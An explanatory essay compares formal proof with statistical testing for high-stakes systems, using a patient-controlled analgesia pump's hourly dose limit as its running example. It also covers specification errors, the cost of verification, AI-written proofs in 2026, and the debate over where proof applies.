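# Formal Proof versus Probabilistic Outputs in High-Stakes Decisions, and the Problem of Translating Requirements into Formal Specifications

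## What a proof guarantees and what a probability offers

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a computer system meets a precisely stated requirement. A program checks the proof step by step. More commonly, engineers gain confidence in a system statistically. They run it on many cases, count the failures, and estimate how often it will fail in use. For language models and other machine-learning systems, the evidence is nearly always statistical.

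A proof covers every case its statement describes and no others, while a test covers only the cases someone tried. But each trial runs the whole system, including parts nobody thought to describe.

A safety rule that an infusion pump must deliver no more than 10 mg in any hour illustrates the difference between a proof and a probability. A patient-controlled analgesia (PCA) pump feeds painkiller into a vein at a steady background rate and adds an extra dose, called a bolus, when the patient presses a button. Too much of an opioid can stop a patient's breathing. Manufacturers recalled infusion pumps 87 times from 2005 through 2009, according to US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures reproduced in the poster *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software* (Kim, Ayoub and colleagues, 2012). Manufacturers keep their real requirements confidential, so researchers often work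 from a mock set, Kansas State University's *Open Patient-Controlled Analgesia Infusion Pump System Requirements* (2020). It includes a similar rule that the pump must refuse a bolus that would take the volume infused over a period past a hard limit from the hospital's drug library, and must then slow to a rate that only keeps the vein open.

### From a sentence to a proof

A formal specification is a statement in a logical language of what a system must do, precise enough for a machine to reason about. Write D(t) for the milligrams the pump has delivered by minute t. The rule then becomes:

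for every t ≥ 0, D(t + 60) − D(t) ≤ 10

(This takes "any hour" to mean any stretch of sixty minutes, rather than each hour on the clock.)

The formula applies to a particular pump only once someone supplies a formal model, a mathematical description of how the system behaves. Suppose the background flow is 2 mg an hour, each bolus adds 3 mg at once, and the pump refuses a bolus whenever the dose of the past hour plus the new bolus would exceed 10 mg. This rule does not always keep the hourly dose within the limit. If the pump starts at minute 0 and someone presses the button at minutes 5, 10 and 15, then by the third press the pump has delivered 6 mg in boluses and 0.5 mg of background flow. The new bolus would bring the total to 9.5 mg, so the pump delivers it. The background flow then continues, taking the total past 10 mg just after minute 30 and to 11 mg by the end of the hour.

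A better rule leaves room for the background flow by allowing a bolus only if the boluses of the past hour, including the new one, total 8 mg or less. In any sixty-minute window, the background flow contributes at most 2 mg. If the window contains boluses, they total at most 8 mg, because the pump counted all of them when it allowed the last one. The window therefore contains at most 10 mg. This argument doesn't depend on when or how often the patient presses the button, or on how long the pump has been running, so it covers infinitely many patterns of use.

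### The tools and their answers

In a machine-checked proof, a program called a proof checker has verified every step. People usually write such proofs in a proof assistant. In Lean, one of the best known, the user enters commands called tactics. Each tactic produces a piece of proof in Lean's core logic, and a small program called the kernel checks that piece, so a bug in a tactic cannot let a false theorem through. The Rocq Prover also relies on a relatively small kernel, and its *Introduction and Contents* lists CompCert, a verified C compiler, among its flagship projects. When a proof fails, the assistant shows the step it rejected or the goal that remains open. A failed attempt is not evidence that the theorem is false, since the user may not have found the right proof.

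Program verifiers work on code directly. Dafny is a programming language with specifications built in, and Verus adds them to Rust programs. The programmer gives a function a precondition, which states what must be true of its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its result. Verus marks these "requires" and "ensures". For the pump, the function that decides on a bolus might have a precondition that the record of the past hour's doses is complete and a postcondition that the granted boluses stay within 8 mg. If the check succeeds, the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition. If it fails, the verifier identifies the clause it could not prove. The code may be wrong, or it may be correct but the verifier needs a hint.

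Many program verifiers hand the hard reasoning to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, put medical-device requirements into this form. One of them demands an alarm if a bolus is active and the infused volume exceeds 400 mL, which becomes:

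(bolus_active and volume > 400) ⇒ alarm_active

A user can check whether a claim follows from a set of requirements by giving the solver the requirements together with the denial of the claim. The result "unsat" means that no case satisfies both, so the claim holds wherever the requirements do. The result "sat" comes with a counterexample, a set of values under which the requirements hold and the claim fails. The solver may also return "unknown", which means it could not determine whether such a case exists. For the faulty pump rule above, a search for any one-hour period with more than 10 mg could return "sat" with button presses at minutes 5, 10 and 15. For the corrected rule, the same search should return "unsat".

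A model checker explores every state that a formal model can reach. In the full paper behind the poster, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) used UPPAAL, a model checker that handles models with clocks, to check a model of a PCA pump. They translated the requirement that no bolus be possible during the pump's power-on self-test into a formula stating that the self-test and a bolus request do not coincide in any state of any run. UPPAAL either confirms that the formula holds or reports a failure, usually with a trace, which is a sequence of events that leads from the start to the violation. Kim and colleagues also used these traces to test a real pump. To steer the pump into a particular state, they asked UPPAAL to prove that the pump never reaches that state, and derived the necessary inputs from the counterexample.

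### What stands behind a probability

A probabilistic output is an answer or program that is right with some probability, which people estimate from tests or past performance. The simplest estimate is test accuracy, the share of test cases that the system gets right. A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. For equipment that must work when called upon, safety engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen use. If a pump passes 1,000 independent tests in a row, its operators can conclude with 95% confidence that its pfd is below about 0.3%, because a pump with a pfd of 0.3% would have only about a 5% chance of doing so (0.997 to the power of 1,000).

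All three figures depend on which cases went into the sample. With the faulty pump rule, if testers let the pump run for an hour before the first press, the background flow already fills 2 mg of the window. The third bolus would bring the total to 11 mg, so the pump blocks it and the test passes. The fault appears only when the presses come soon after the start. Suppose this happens in one test session in a hundred but in one session in five on a ward where patients wake from surgery in pain. The tests then yield a pfd of about 1% for a pump that overdoses 20% of the patients on that ward. The 1% is calculated correctly, but the sample has too few sessions with early presses to represent the ward. Similarly, a system may be well calibrated on the adults in its test data but badly overconfident about children.

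The early-press fault exists outside this toy example. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Early Validation of High-level System Requirements with Event Calculus*, found it in their formal model of the Kansas State requirements. They set the limit at two and a half boluses in four hours and started the pump at minute 60. With button presses at minutes 300, 340 and 380, the pump refused the third bolus and the patient was safe. With presses at 100, 140 and 180, the dose exceeded the limit between roughly minute 295 and minute 340. The requirements limited boluses but contained no protection against an overdose from the background flow, an omission that the specification's authors confirmed was unintentional. Vašíček and colleagues say they had to be "lucky" to choose times that exposed it, just as in ordinary testing. They then fixed a sequence of events and used the software to search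 over dose limits and window lengths, which revealed the overdose in an everyday scenario with a single bolus. After they repaired the model, the same search found nothing, but they note that this is not a proof, since another scenario might still produce an overdose. A formal model gives full coverage only when it comes with an argument, or an exhaustive search, that leaves no case out.

Testers can try every input to a component that has only ten, but they cannot do this for most systems, and the gaps in their tests are hard to see. In *Formal methods + AI*, the verification company Galois gives the example of a model of how the body regulates blood sugar, which takes readings from a glucose monitor and an insulin pump as inputs. Testers might cover the full range of both sensors and assume that they have covered every real situation, but the readings also reflect meals, exercise and hormones,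 which the sensors do not measure separately. Neural networks are even harder to test because similar inputs can produce very different outputs. For example, noise too faint for a person to notice can cause a network to label a picture of a dog as an "ostrich". Good results on two similar cases therefore do not guarantee good results on the cases between them.

Statistical evidence has one large advantage over proof, which is that it is available even where nobody can write a specification. No one knows how to define, in terms of pixel values, what makes an image show a stop sign, but people can label a thousand photographs and count how many a classifier gets wrong.

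### The chain from intent to patient

A series of translations separates the people who want a safe pump from the person attached to it. It begins with intent, which is what the people responsible want the system to do, whether or not they wrote it down.

| Stage | The dose limit at that stage |
|---|---|
| Intent | Relieve the patient's pain without endangering breathing |
| Written requirement | No more than 10 mg in any hour |
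| Formal specification | For every t ≥ 0, D(t + 60) − D(t) ≤ 10 |
| Formal model | Equations for how background flow and boluses raise D |
| Running code | The program on the pump's processor, with the motor and sensors attached to it |
| Patient | The drug that enters this person's blood, and its effect |

The proof about the corrected rule covers one link in this chain, the one between the formal specification and the formal model. A program verifier checks the code itself, though still under assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. The other links need other evidence. If 10 mg an hour is too much for a frail patient, the drug does harm even though the proof is valid. The same can happen if a pharmacist prints the wrong concentration on the label, because the pump delivers milliliters and the milligrams in D are calculated from the concentration. Hall and Eiers warn that verification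 can succeed while checking the wrong specification. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, states that the software can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". For proofs that may be deceptive, including AI-generated proofs that no one has reviewed, it recommends a tool that compares the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. A person still has to check that the trusted copy expresses what was intended.

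Kim and colleagues followed most of this chain with a real device. They began with 97 safety requirements and a reference model, both from the FDA's generic pump project. They could formalize and check 20 of the requirements, and all 20 held. Another 23 could be formalized, but the model lacked the necessary detail, such as how the pump calculates the drug left in its reservoir. They judged that 31 more, such as the requirement that the bolus flow rate be programmable, could only be validated on the finished implementation. The last 23 either concerned the pump's surroundings or were too vague, such as one requiring that interruptions at low flow be "minimal". The proofs covered about a fifth of the list, and a more detailed model might have raised that to 43 of the 97. These results are for one pump in 2011, and the proportions would differ elsewhere.

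Even among the 20, the proved statement was sometimes narrower than the written one. The FDA's text required the self-test to take no longer than a set time. The model did not include details of the self-test, so Kim and colleagues proved instead that the pump raises an alarm if the test overruns. That is a sensible reading, and it fits the alarm state in the FDA's model, but a pump whose self-test always overran would satisfy it as long as it raised the alarm each time.

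They then generated C code from the verified model, wrote by hand the "glue" that connects it to the hardware, and installed it on a prototype built from a used pump. To check one requirement, they paused an infusion, waited past the permitted time and saw the alarm appear. This run exercised the generated code, the glue and the processor together, none of which the proof about the model had fully covered, but it tested a pause at only one moment. Kim and colleagues concluded that model checking cannot completely replace testing, because a deployed device operates in a real environment and contains parts that no one can formalize. Their bench test took its expected result from the written requirement, so it could not have revealed a mistake in that requirement. Only observation of patients could have done so.

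Anyone who commissions or judges a proof therefore faces two questions. The first is when it is worth the effort to guarantee one link for every case, if testing takes less effort and gives partial evidence about the whole chain. The second is what can go wrong in the links before the proof, where a person or a language model turns an intention into a sentence and the sentence into a formula. A change in meaning at either step is a translation error, which the proof checker cannot detect because it receives only the formula.

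## Deciding whether a proof is worth its cost

A proof is worth buying when it costs less than the losses it is likely to prevent. Let N be the number of decisions a system will make over its working life, L the average loss from a wrong decision, and d the fall in the error rate that the proof brings if the formal version is faithful, meaning that it means what the informal original meant. Let q be the chance that the formal version is wrong, and C the cost of the whole exercise. The proof pays if:

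C < N × L × d × (1 − q)

Suppose a hospital group's software will check 1,000,000 prescriptions and get 1 in 10,000 wrong, and each error costs the group $20,000. Without a proof, the group can expect 100 errors and a loss of $2 million. A proof that removes 90% of the errors would save $1.8 million. If q is the chance of a translation error, and such an error would wipe out these savings, the proof saves (1 − q) × $1.8 million on average. A proof that costs $500,000 is then worth buying if q is below about 72%. If q is 60%, the group would come out $220,000 ahead on average.

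This tolerance is so high partly because the example assumes that a wrong formal version is useless but harmless. It also assumes that the other numbers are known. If the true error rate is 1 in 100,000, the proof prevents nine errors and saves $180,000, which is less than the proof costs even if the translation is perfect. A buyer therefore needs a rough measurement of the present error rate before commissioning a proof. The buyer also needs evidence for the 90%, which could come from going through a log of past errors and marking those that the proposed formal property would have ruled out. The chance of a translation error is the hardest number to estimate, because the proof gives no evidence about it.

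### A wrong rule repeats its mistake

A formal rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same inputs, so if it is wrong about one kind of case, it is wrong every time that case occurs. Suppose a guideline calls for a reduced dose when a measure of kidney function is 30 or lower, but the person who formalizes it writes "lower than 30". Every patient who measures exactly 30 then gets the full dose. A proof that the program follows the rule guarantees this outcome, because it rules out even the accidental departures from the rule that might have given a few of these patients the reduced dose.

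Statistical systems have systematic faults as well, but many of their errors are scattered. A language model may misread one doctor's note and read a similar one correctly a minute later. The difference matters even when the average number of errors is the same. Over a million decisions, a statistical system that errs independently in 1 case in 10,000 would make 100 errors on average, and so would a verified rule that has a 1% chance of being wrong about 1% of patients. The statistical system would almost always make between 70 and 130. The verified rule would probably make none, but it has a 1% chance of making 10,000, all of them on the same group of patients.

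This changes the break-even point. Suppose a wrong formal version removes no errors and adds 1,000 new ones before anyone notices, at a cost of $20 million. The proof now pays only if q is below about 6%, compared with 72% when a wrong version did no harm. If staff catch the problem after 100 new errors, the limit is about 34%. Monitoring the system in use can therefore be worth as much as a better translation.

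Repetition also makes errors easier to find and undo. Once someone notices one wrong dose, a search of the records for patients with a value of 30 will find all the others. If a rule gets 1% of cases wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. But the reviewer must know the right answer from a source other than the rule, or the error will look like a correct result.

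### How many tests a low failure rate needs

That figure of 300 comes from the same formula as the 1,000 pump tests described earlier. If a system fails with probability p on each use, and the uses are independent, its chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough tests that a system with a failure rate of p would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

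(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. Supporting a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, and supporting a rate of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion.

In practice, a system has to be much better than the claim to pass reliably. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of getting through the 30,000 tests without a failure. One that is ten times better still has about a 26% chance of failing at least once. If one test fails, testers need about 47,000 tests in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim. If engineers fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, the count starts again.

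The tests cost money too. If a pharmacist charges $20 to work out the correct answer for each one, 30,000 tests cost $600,000, which is more than the proof in the example. The tests only measure the error rate, unless they expose faults that someone can fix.

Independence is a strong assumption. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) use the same model of independent uses, but they warn that there are often good reasons to expect correlated failures. They cite earlier work by Salako and a colleague in which small departures from independence greatly changed the conclusion. Suppose testers build 30,000 tests by taking 100 prescriptions from each of 300 patients. If whether the software fails depends on the patient and not on the prescription, the testers have only 300 independent tests, which support a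 failure rate of 1 in 100.

For the most demanding systems, testing would take too long to be practical. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) about software such as aircraft flight controls, where the target can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, supporting that target takes 3 billion hours of failure-free running, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years.

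Butler and Finelli also considered whether separate teams could avoid this problem by writing several versions of the program and combining their outputs by vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two will almost never fail together. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and experiments had found versions failing together more often than independence would predict. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the combined system for as long as they would a single program.

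In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini found a similar limit using Bayesian reasoning, in which an assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. If the assessor initially treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n uses without a failure, the chance of surviving another m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). The chance that the system will last as long again is therefore only about one half. An assessor who wants to claim a billion safe hours after a few thousand hours of testing must have been almost convinced that the system was that safe before testing began.

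Littlewood and Strigini looked for that prior conviction in other evidence, such as good development practice, experience with similar products and formal proof, and judged that none of it could justify such extreme figures. A proof doesn't depend on how many tests have been run, but its specification may still be wrong. If the chance of that is 1 in 100, the proof alone cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion.

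Most decisions in medicine and finance do not need such extreme figures. Where 1 in 1,000 is acceptable, 3,000 tests are enough, and a proof needs another justification.

### What tips the balance

The break-even point changes greatly with circumstances, as variations on the prescription example show. All of them return to the assumption that a wrong formal version is useless but not harmful.

| Circumstances | Saving if the formal version is right | Chance of translation error at which the proof stops paying |
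|---|---|---|
| Original example | $1.8 million | 72% |
| Ten times as many decisions | $18 million | 97% |
| Proof arrives halfway through the system's life | $0.9 million | 44% |
| A later check already catches 80% of errors | $0.36 million | Never pays |

The most common reason a proof is worth its cost is that the code is reused. If the code runs in thousands of products, the cost of the proof is spread over all of them. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, a Substack essay on security funding, recommends small, widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as a lower-risk bet, provided there are concrete plans for getting the verified code adopted. Those plans matter because a verified library can't prevent losses until people switch to it.

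The case for proof is stronger when a system may be attacked. Both the decision rule and the test formula assume that failing inputs turn up at random, but an attacker looks for them. Someone who knows about a flaw that ordinary use would trigger once in a billion times can trigger it on the first attempt, so the measured failure rate gives almost no information about the risk. A proof that no input can cause a certain failure also covers inputs chosen by an attacker, as long as the attack stays within what the formal model describes. Cryspen, which sells verified cryptographic software, makes a related point in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. It says that proof can remove whole classes of bugs, such as memory-safety bugs, where a program reads or writes memory it should not touch. Testers can then concentrate on the code that has no proof.

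Irreversible harm also favors proof. The decision rule uses averages, which make sense when gains in some cases can offset losses in others. But a trading firm that has lost all its capital cannot make it back on later trades, and no saving elsewhere compensates a patient who has died. A buyer can allow for this by setting L well above the direct loss from an error, or by fixing a maximum loss that the system must never be able to cause. Chip designers rely on formal methods more than most programmers do, partly because they cannot patch a flaw in silicon after the chip ships.

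Other circumstances favor a probabilistic output, most clearly when no one can write down a criterion for the right answer, as with the stop signs in photographs. No one can write down a criterion for a tumor on a scan either, so developers can only compare a classifier's answers with biopsy results and count the errors.

A cheap check later in the process weakens the case for proof even where a criterion exists. In the last row of the table, pharmacists catch four out of five errors before the drug reaches the patient, so only 20 errors get through. A proof that prevented 18 of those would save less than it costs. This result holds only if pharmacists keep checking as carefully once they come to trust the software.

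Urgency matters because a proof has no value until it is finished. If a system will be used for one year and the proof takes six months, the system will make half its decisions before the proof is finished. The delay is worse if the hospital waits for the proof before using a system that would have prevented harm from the first day. A patient who needs treatment within the hour benefits more from a fairly reliable answer now than from a certain one next week.

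### What proofs have cost

Until recently the cost of a proof, C, was so large that few projects could consider one. Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, recalls that engineers long considered verification useful only in very niche cases, if at all. The standard example is seL4, a verified microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls access to the processor and memory). Verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is about half a working day per line of code. At a notional $200,000 per person-year, the proof would cost $4 million, and the prescription software would have to make more than 2.2 million decisions to recover that sum, even with no risk of a translation error.

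Other projects had similar burdens. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Even in Dafny, which automates much of the proof, programmers often have to add hints, such as a statement of what stays true each time a loop repeats. Most software developers have never learned to write such hints.

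Language models have changed how much work a proof takes. In *Prediction* (December 2025), Kleppmann argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model because its mistakes do so little damage. If the model produces nonsense, the proof checker rejects it and the model tries again. Few other tasks people give language models have such a check, and a wrong summary or diagnosis looks much like a right one.

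Theorem, a company that builds AI tools for verification, made an early comparison in *lf-lean*. Models translated all 1,276 statements of a logic textbook from Rocq into Lean and proved each translation correct. They completed 97% on their own. Theorem's staff spent about two person-days proving six very hard statements, and the models then finished the rest. The company estimates that the whole task would have taken three person-months by hand, but nobody did the work by hand to check. The two days also exclude the time spent building the tools. The task was unusually well suited to automation because a program could generate each specification from the original Rocq code, so nobody had to interpret an informal requirement.

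The largest demonstration so far is Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, published on October 22, 2026. In this joint project with Theorem, the model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests widely used open-source software by fuzzing, which means generating huge numbers of inputs, feeding them to the software and watching for crashes. Each library has one or more entry points for fuzzing, small pieces of code that take a block of bytes and pass it to the library.

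Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems. A fuzzer tries only as many inputs as time allows. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover every input under 64 MB and show that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The approach avoids most of the difficulty of translating requirements, because the test entry points already existed and everyone agrees that a library should not crash.

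Along the way, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years in software that Google's service was already fuzzing. This is good evidence that heavy testing misses bugs, but weaker evidence that finding them takes a proof, because, as Anthropic notes, AI can now easily find bugs in most software. Attempting a proof still helps, because a false claim cannot be proved, and the step where the attempt gets stuck often points to the input that breaks the program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a smaller case, where an Anthropic engineer had Claude formalize a software kit for building AI agents and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call this an excellent way to find bugs, but add that it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. For a buyer, the bugs found are a benefit of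 attempting a proof, even if nobody finishes it.

The libraries' proofs cover only 239 entry points, not everything the libraries can do. A library that reads image files could turn every picture upside down and still satisfy the theorem, because that is not a crash. The proofs also apply only to code compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor, and running in a formal model of Linux. The same source code compiled for the x86 processors in most servers is a different sequence of instructions and would need its own proof. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. A week after Anthropic's study, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 announced a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, so this gap may not last long.

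*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives its count in the title, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) credits Claude with a billion lines of Rocq for the same project. Neither number is a good guide to cost, because machine-written lines take computing time rather than years of an expert's life.

A project at Google DeepMind gives a better idea of where the human effort now goes. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code behind the messaging app Signal, including the secrecy of the initial key exchange. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives the figure as "over three million". The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions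 of the processor, which a reader must check or trust. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, while the agents that wrote the proofs worked on their own. The result covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole Signal library, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out.

Suppose such tools cut the cost of the prescription proof from $500,000 to $50,000. If a wrong specification is harmless, the break-even chance of a translation error rises from 72% to 97%, so the proof is worth buying unless an error is almost certain. If a wrong specification adds 1,000 errors, the break-even chance rises only from about 6% to about 8%. Cheaper proofs therefore do little for a buyer whose main risk is a wrong specification. This is the practical meaning of Tolmach and Klaus's remark that the bottleneck has moved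 to specification, modeling and the choice of assumptions.

### The dispute over where proof applies

Some researchers hope to use formal proof to guarantee that AI systems will behave safely. Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argued against this in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk to AI safety researchers. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool that tests Python programs on random inputs, and supports formal verification as one method among several, but objects to the larger claims people make for it.

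One objection is that even a small language model has a few billion numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Analysts can simplify the problem by treating those parameters as exact real numbers, but computers round them, and Hatfield-Dodds argues that this makes conclusions about exact numbers irrelevant to the actual model.

Another is about knowledge of the world. The paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes to combine a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system safe with respect to both. Hatfield-Dodds argues that this only moves the problem, since someone must now show that the model of the world is accurate enough, and that the time would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong. One example in the talk is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that machines for making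 DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds calls this a request for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since biologists do not know what much of human DNA does and so nobody could write the specification.

In the talk, Hatfield-Dodds is much more supportive of using AI to write verified software, but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI systems, because ordinary software will not match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, and the risks of using machine learning for those tasks will remain.

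Advocates of proof reply that most of their goals are more modest than the DNA example suggests. Engineers build reliable bridges without a complete theory of the physical world. They follow rules about loads and materials that have worked for a long time, and a proof assistant could confirm that a design obeys every rule. Anyone could then recheck the proof without trusting the designer. Advocates add that attackers with AI will find whatever flaws testing misses, so testing that was enough to guard against accidental failures will no longer be enough.

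However, bridge design rules work well partly because the people who follow them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to fall could look for a design that satisfies every rule but collapses for a reason the rules don't cover, and a proof of compliance would not reveal the flaw. So the argument from attackers supports proof only where the specification covers everything an attacker can do. That is feasible for a program that reads a block of bytes, because the set of possible inputs is known exactly. It is much harder for a bridge, and nobody knows how to do it for the effects of a DNA sequence on a human body.

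The results of 2026 support part of each position. Proof has spread through ordinary software much faster than its reputation in 2024 suggested, and Keles, who in 2025 urged people to keep testing as well as verifying, now considers it mainstream. But the libraries and the Signal code are conventional programs with exactly defined inputs. Neither project includes a proof about the behavior of a neural network or the physical world, so the objections about size and knowledge still stand.

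Keles draws the boundary inside software as well. A database is like a car's engine: its job is simple, and engineers can define it mathematically. A user interface is like the car's seat, which has to suit people's bodies and tastes, and no formula defines a correct one. The closer a layer of software is to its users, the less of its quality a specification can capture. By this standard, a bank can reasonably ask for a proof that its ledger never creates or loses money in a transfer, but not for a proof that its loan officers' software gives good advice. It could still prove narrower things about that software, such as that it never recommends a loan above a legal limit.

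In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected that proofs about programs would never go through the social process by which mathematicians come to believe a theorem, in which they read, criticize and use it. DeMillo and Lipton renew this objection in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), in response to OpenAI's release of 722 AI-written mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. They argue that human attention is limited and that so many unread proofs will exhaust it.

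The objection has less force for software than for mathematics. Mathematicians read proofs partly to understand why a theorem is true, while a hospital only needs its software to stay within the dose limit, and a proof checker can confirm that without anyone reading the proof. But people must still judge whether the theorem expresses the intended requirement, and the shortage of attention is a real problem there. Keles argues that when a proof took years, the researchers' reputations and extensive peer review gave some assurance that they had proved something worthwhile, and even then verified systems had bugs. Now that AI can produce proofs in bulk, neither safeguard can keep up. Keles therefore wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties proved and the assumptions made.

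## Choosing what to prove and what to assume

Keles asks people to name the properties they proved and the assumptions they made, but someone must first choose them. A concurrent queue, for example, is a list in memory that several parts of a program add to and remove from at the same time. Tolmach and Klaus note that a team could prove that the queue never corrupts memory, that items leave in the order they arrived, or that one stalled part of the program cannot stop all the others. The team must also decide whether to assume that memory can run out, and which operations to assume happen in a single, uninterruptible step. Each combination gives a different theorem, and a queue can satisfy one and violate another. Kleppmann notes that writing a specification still takes expertise, though it is far quicker than writing a proof by hand.

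### Types of property

Generic properties such as memory safety need the least translation, because they mean the same thing for every program. Defining memory safety for a pump requires no input from a doctor. The proofs about 123 open-source libraries covered properties of this kind. In the decision rule, the chance of a translation error, q, is small for these properties, but the fall in the error rate, d, may be small too, since a pump that never crashes can still deliver ten times the right dose.

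Functional correctness means that a program computes the right result for every input, so someone has to define the right result. For a program that sorts a list, two clauses are enough: the output is in order, and it contains exactly the items in the input. The definition is much longer for an operating system kernel. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel's code behaves exactly as specified, and Tolmach and Klaus stress that the specification took years of expert work. Even for the pump's bolus function, the sentence "no more than 10 mg in any hour" leaves questions open, such as what to do when someone resets the clock.

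System-level safety concerns effects in the world, such as whether the patient keeps breathing. Proving it would require a model of the motor, the tubing and the patient's response to the drug. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares such models with those that structural engineers use for buildings and bridges, which can usefully estimate how likely a bridge is to fail but can't guarantee that it won't. For the pump, it usually makes more sense to prove the dose limit and rely on clinical trials for the link between dose and breathing.

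### Properties a language cannot express

The choice of specification language also limits what a team can prove. TLA+, a language for describing systems in which many things happen at once, attracted a lot of enthusiasm in September 2026 after an Anthropic engineer used it with an AI model to find bugs. In *What TLA+ can and can't check*, Wayne (2026), who has taught and promoted TLA+ for years, welcomed the interest but warned against expecting too much of the language.

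A TLA+ specification describes a system as a set of behaviors, each a sequence of states. An invariant, such as "at most one traffic light is green", must be true in every state. An action property, such as "the total dose delivered never goes down", restricts each step from one state to the next. Both are safety properties, which roughly require that something bad never happens. A liveness property, such as "every request for a bolus eventually gets a response", requires that something good eventually happens. A pump's specification needs both safety and liveness properties, because a pump that never delivers any drug satisfies every dose limit.

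The table applies the limits that Wayne describes to the pump.

| Property that TLA+ cannot express directly | Reason |
|---|---|
| Pausing and then resuming restores the earlier flow rate | A safety property can look at one state or one step, but not at two steps together |
| The alarm sounds within five seconds | TLA+ has an order of events but no real time |
| Rounding errors in the dose stay below 0.01 mg | TLA+ has no floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use |
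| Some sequence of events leads to a bolus | A property must hold for all behaviors, so it cannot say that at least one exists |
| For the same button presses, battery-saving mode never uses more power than normal mode | Refuting this takes two behaviors, and TLA+ judges each one alone |
| The pump responds to 95% of presses within 5 milliseconds | A percentile describes a set of behaviors |

A property that compares behaviors is a hyperproperty. Many security properties are hyperproperties. For example, a program keeps a password secret if an outsider would see the same thing whatever the password was.

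Several of these have workarounds. A specification can keep a history of past states in an extra variable, or run two copies of the system and compare them. A user can find out whether a bolus is possible by claiming that it never happens and looking for a counterexample, as Kim and colleagues did with UPPAAL. But a reviewer then has to understand any extra variable or second copy, even though it is not part of the real system. Another language may be a better choice. For example, UPPAAL has clocks, which suit it to a rule about any sixty-minute period.

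### Design, source code or compiled code

Trying to prove properties of an abstract design can reveal mistakes before anyone writes the program. Designs are also much smaller than programs, so a model checker has a better chance of exploring every state. But programmers can implement a correct design incorrectly.

A proof about source code removes that risk, but it needs a mathematical description of the programming language, which is hard to produce. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) reports that even for C, no single verifier handles the whole language, and the leading ones describe memory in different ways. The proof also relies on the compiler to preserve the program's meaning, and compilers have many bugs.

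A proof about compiled code avoids both problems. Keles adds that programs in many languages become instructions for the same processor, so one description of the processor covers them all. That description still has to be accurate, as does the description of how the operating system runs the program. Reviewers may also find the theorem harder to read, because a compiled program has memory locations in place of named variables such as "dose".

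For a pump, it might be sensible to check the dosing rules at the design level, where doctors can follow them, and to prove that the compiled code is memory-safe, a property with a standard definition. But neither proof would show that the code implements the dosing rules.

### The gap between a model and its code

When a person or a language model reads a program and writes a formal model of it, the formal model is one reader's interpretation. Tolmach and Klaus warn that the formal model can omit the path the program takes after an error, and that proofs about it will still succeed.

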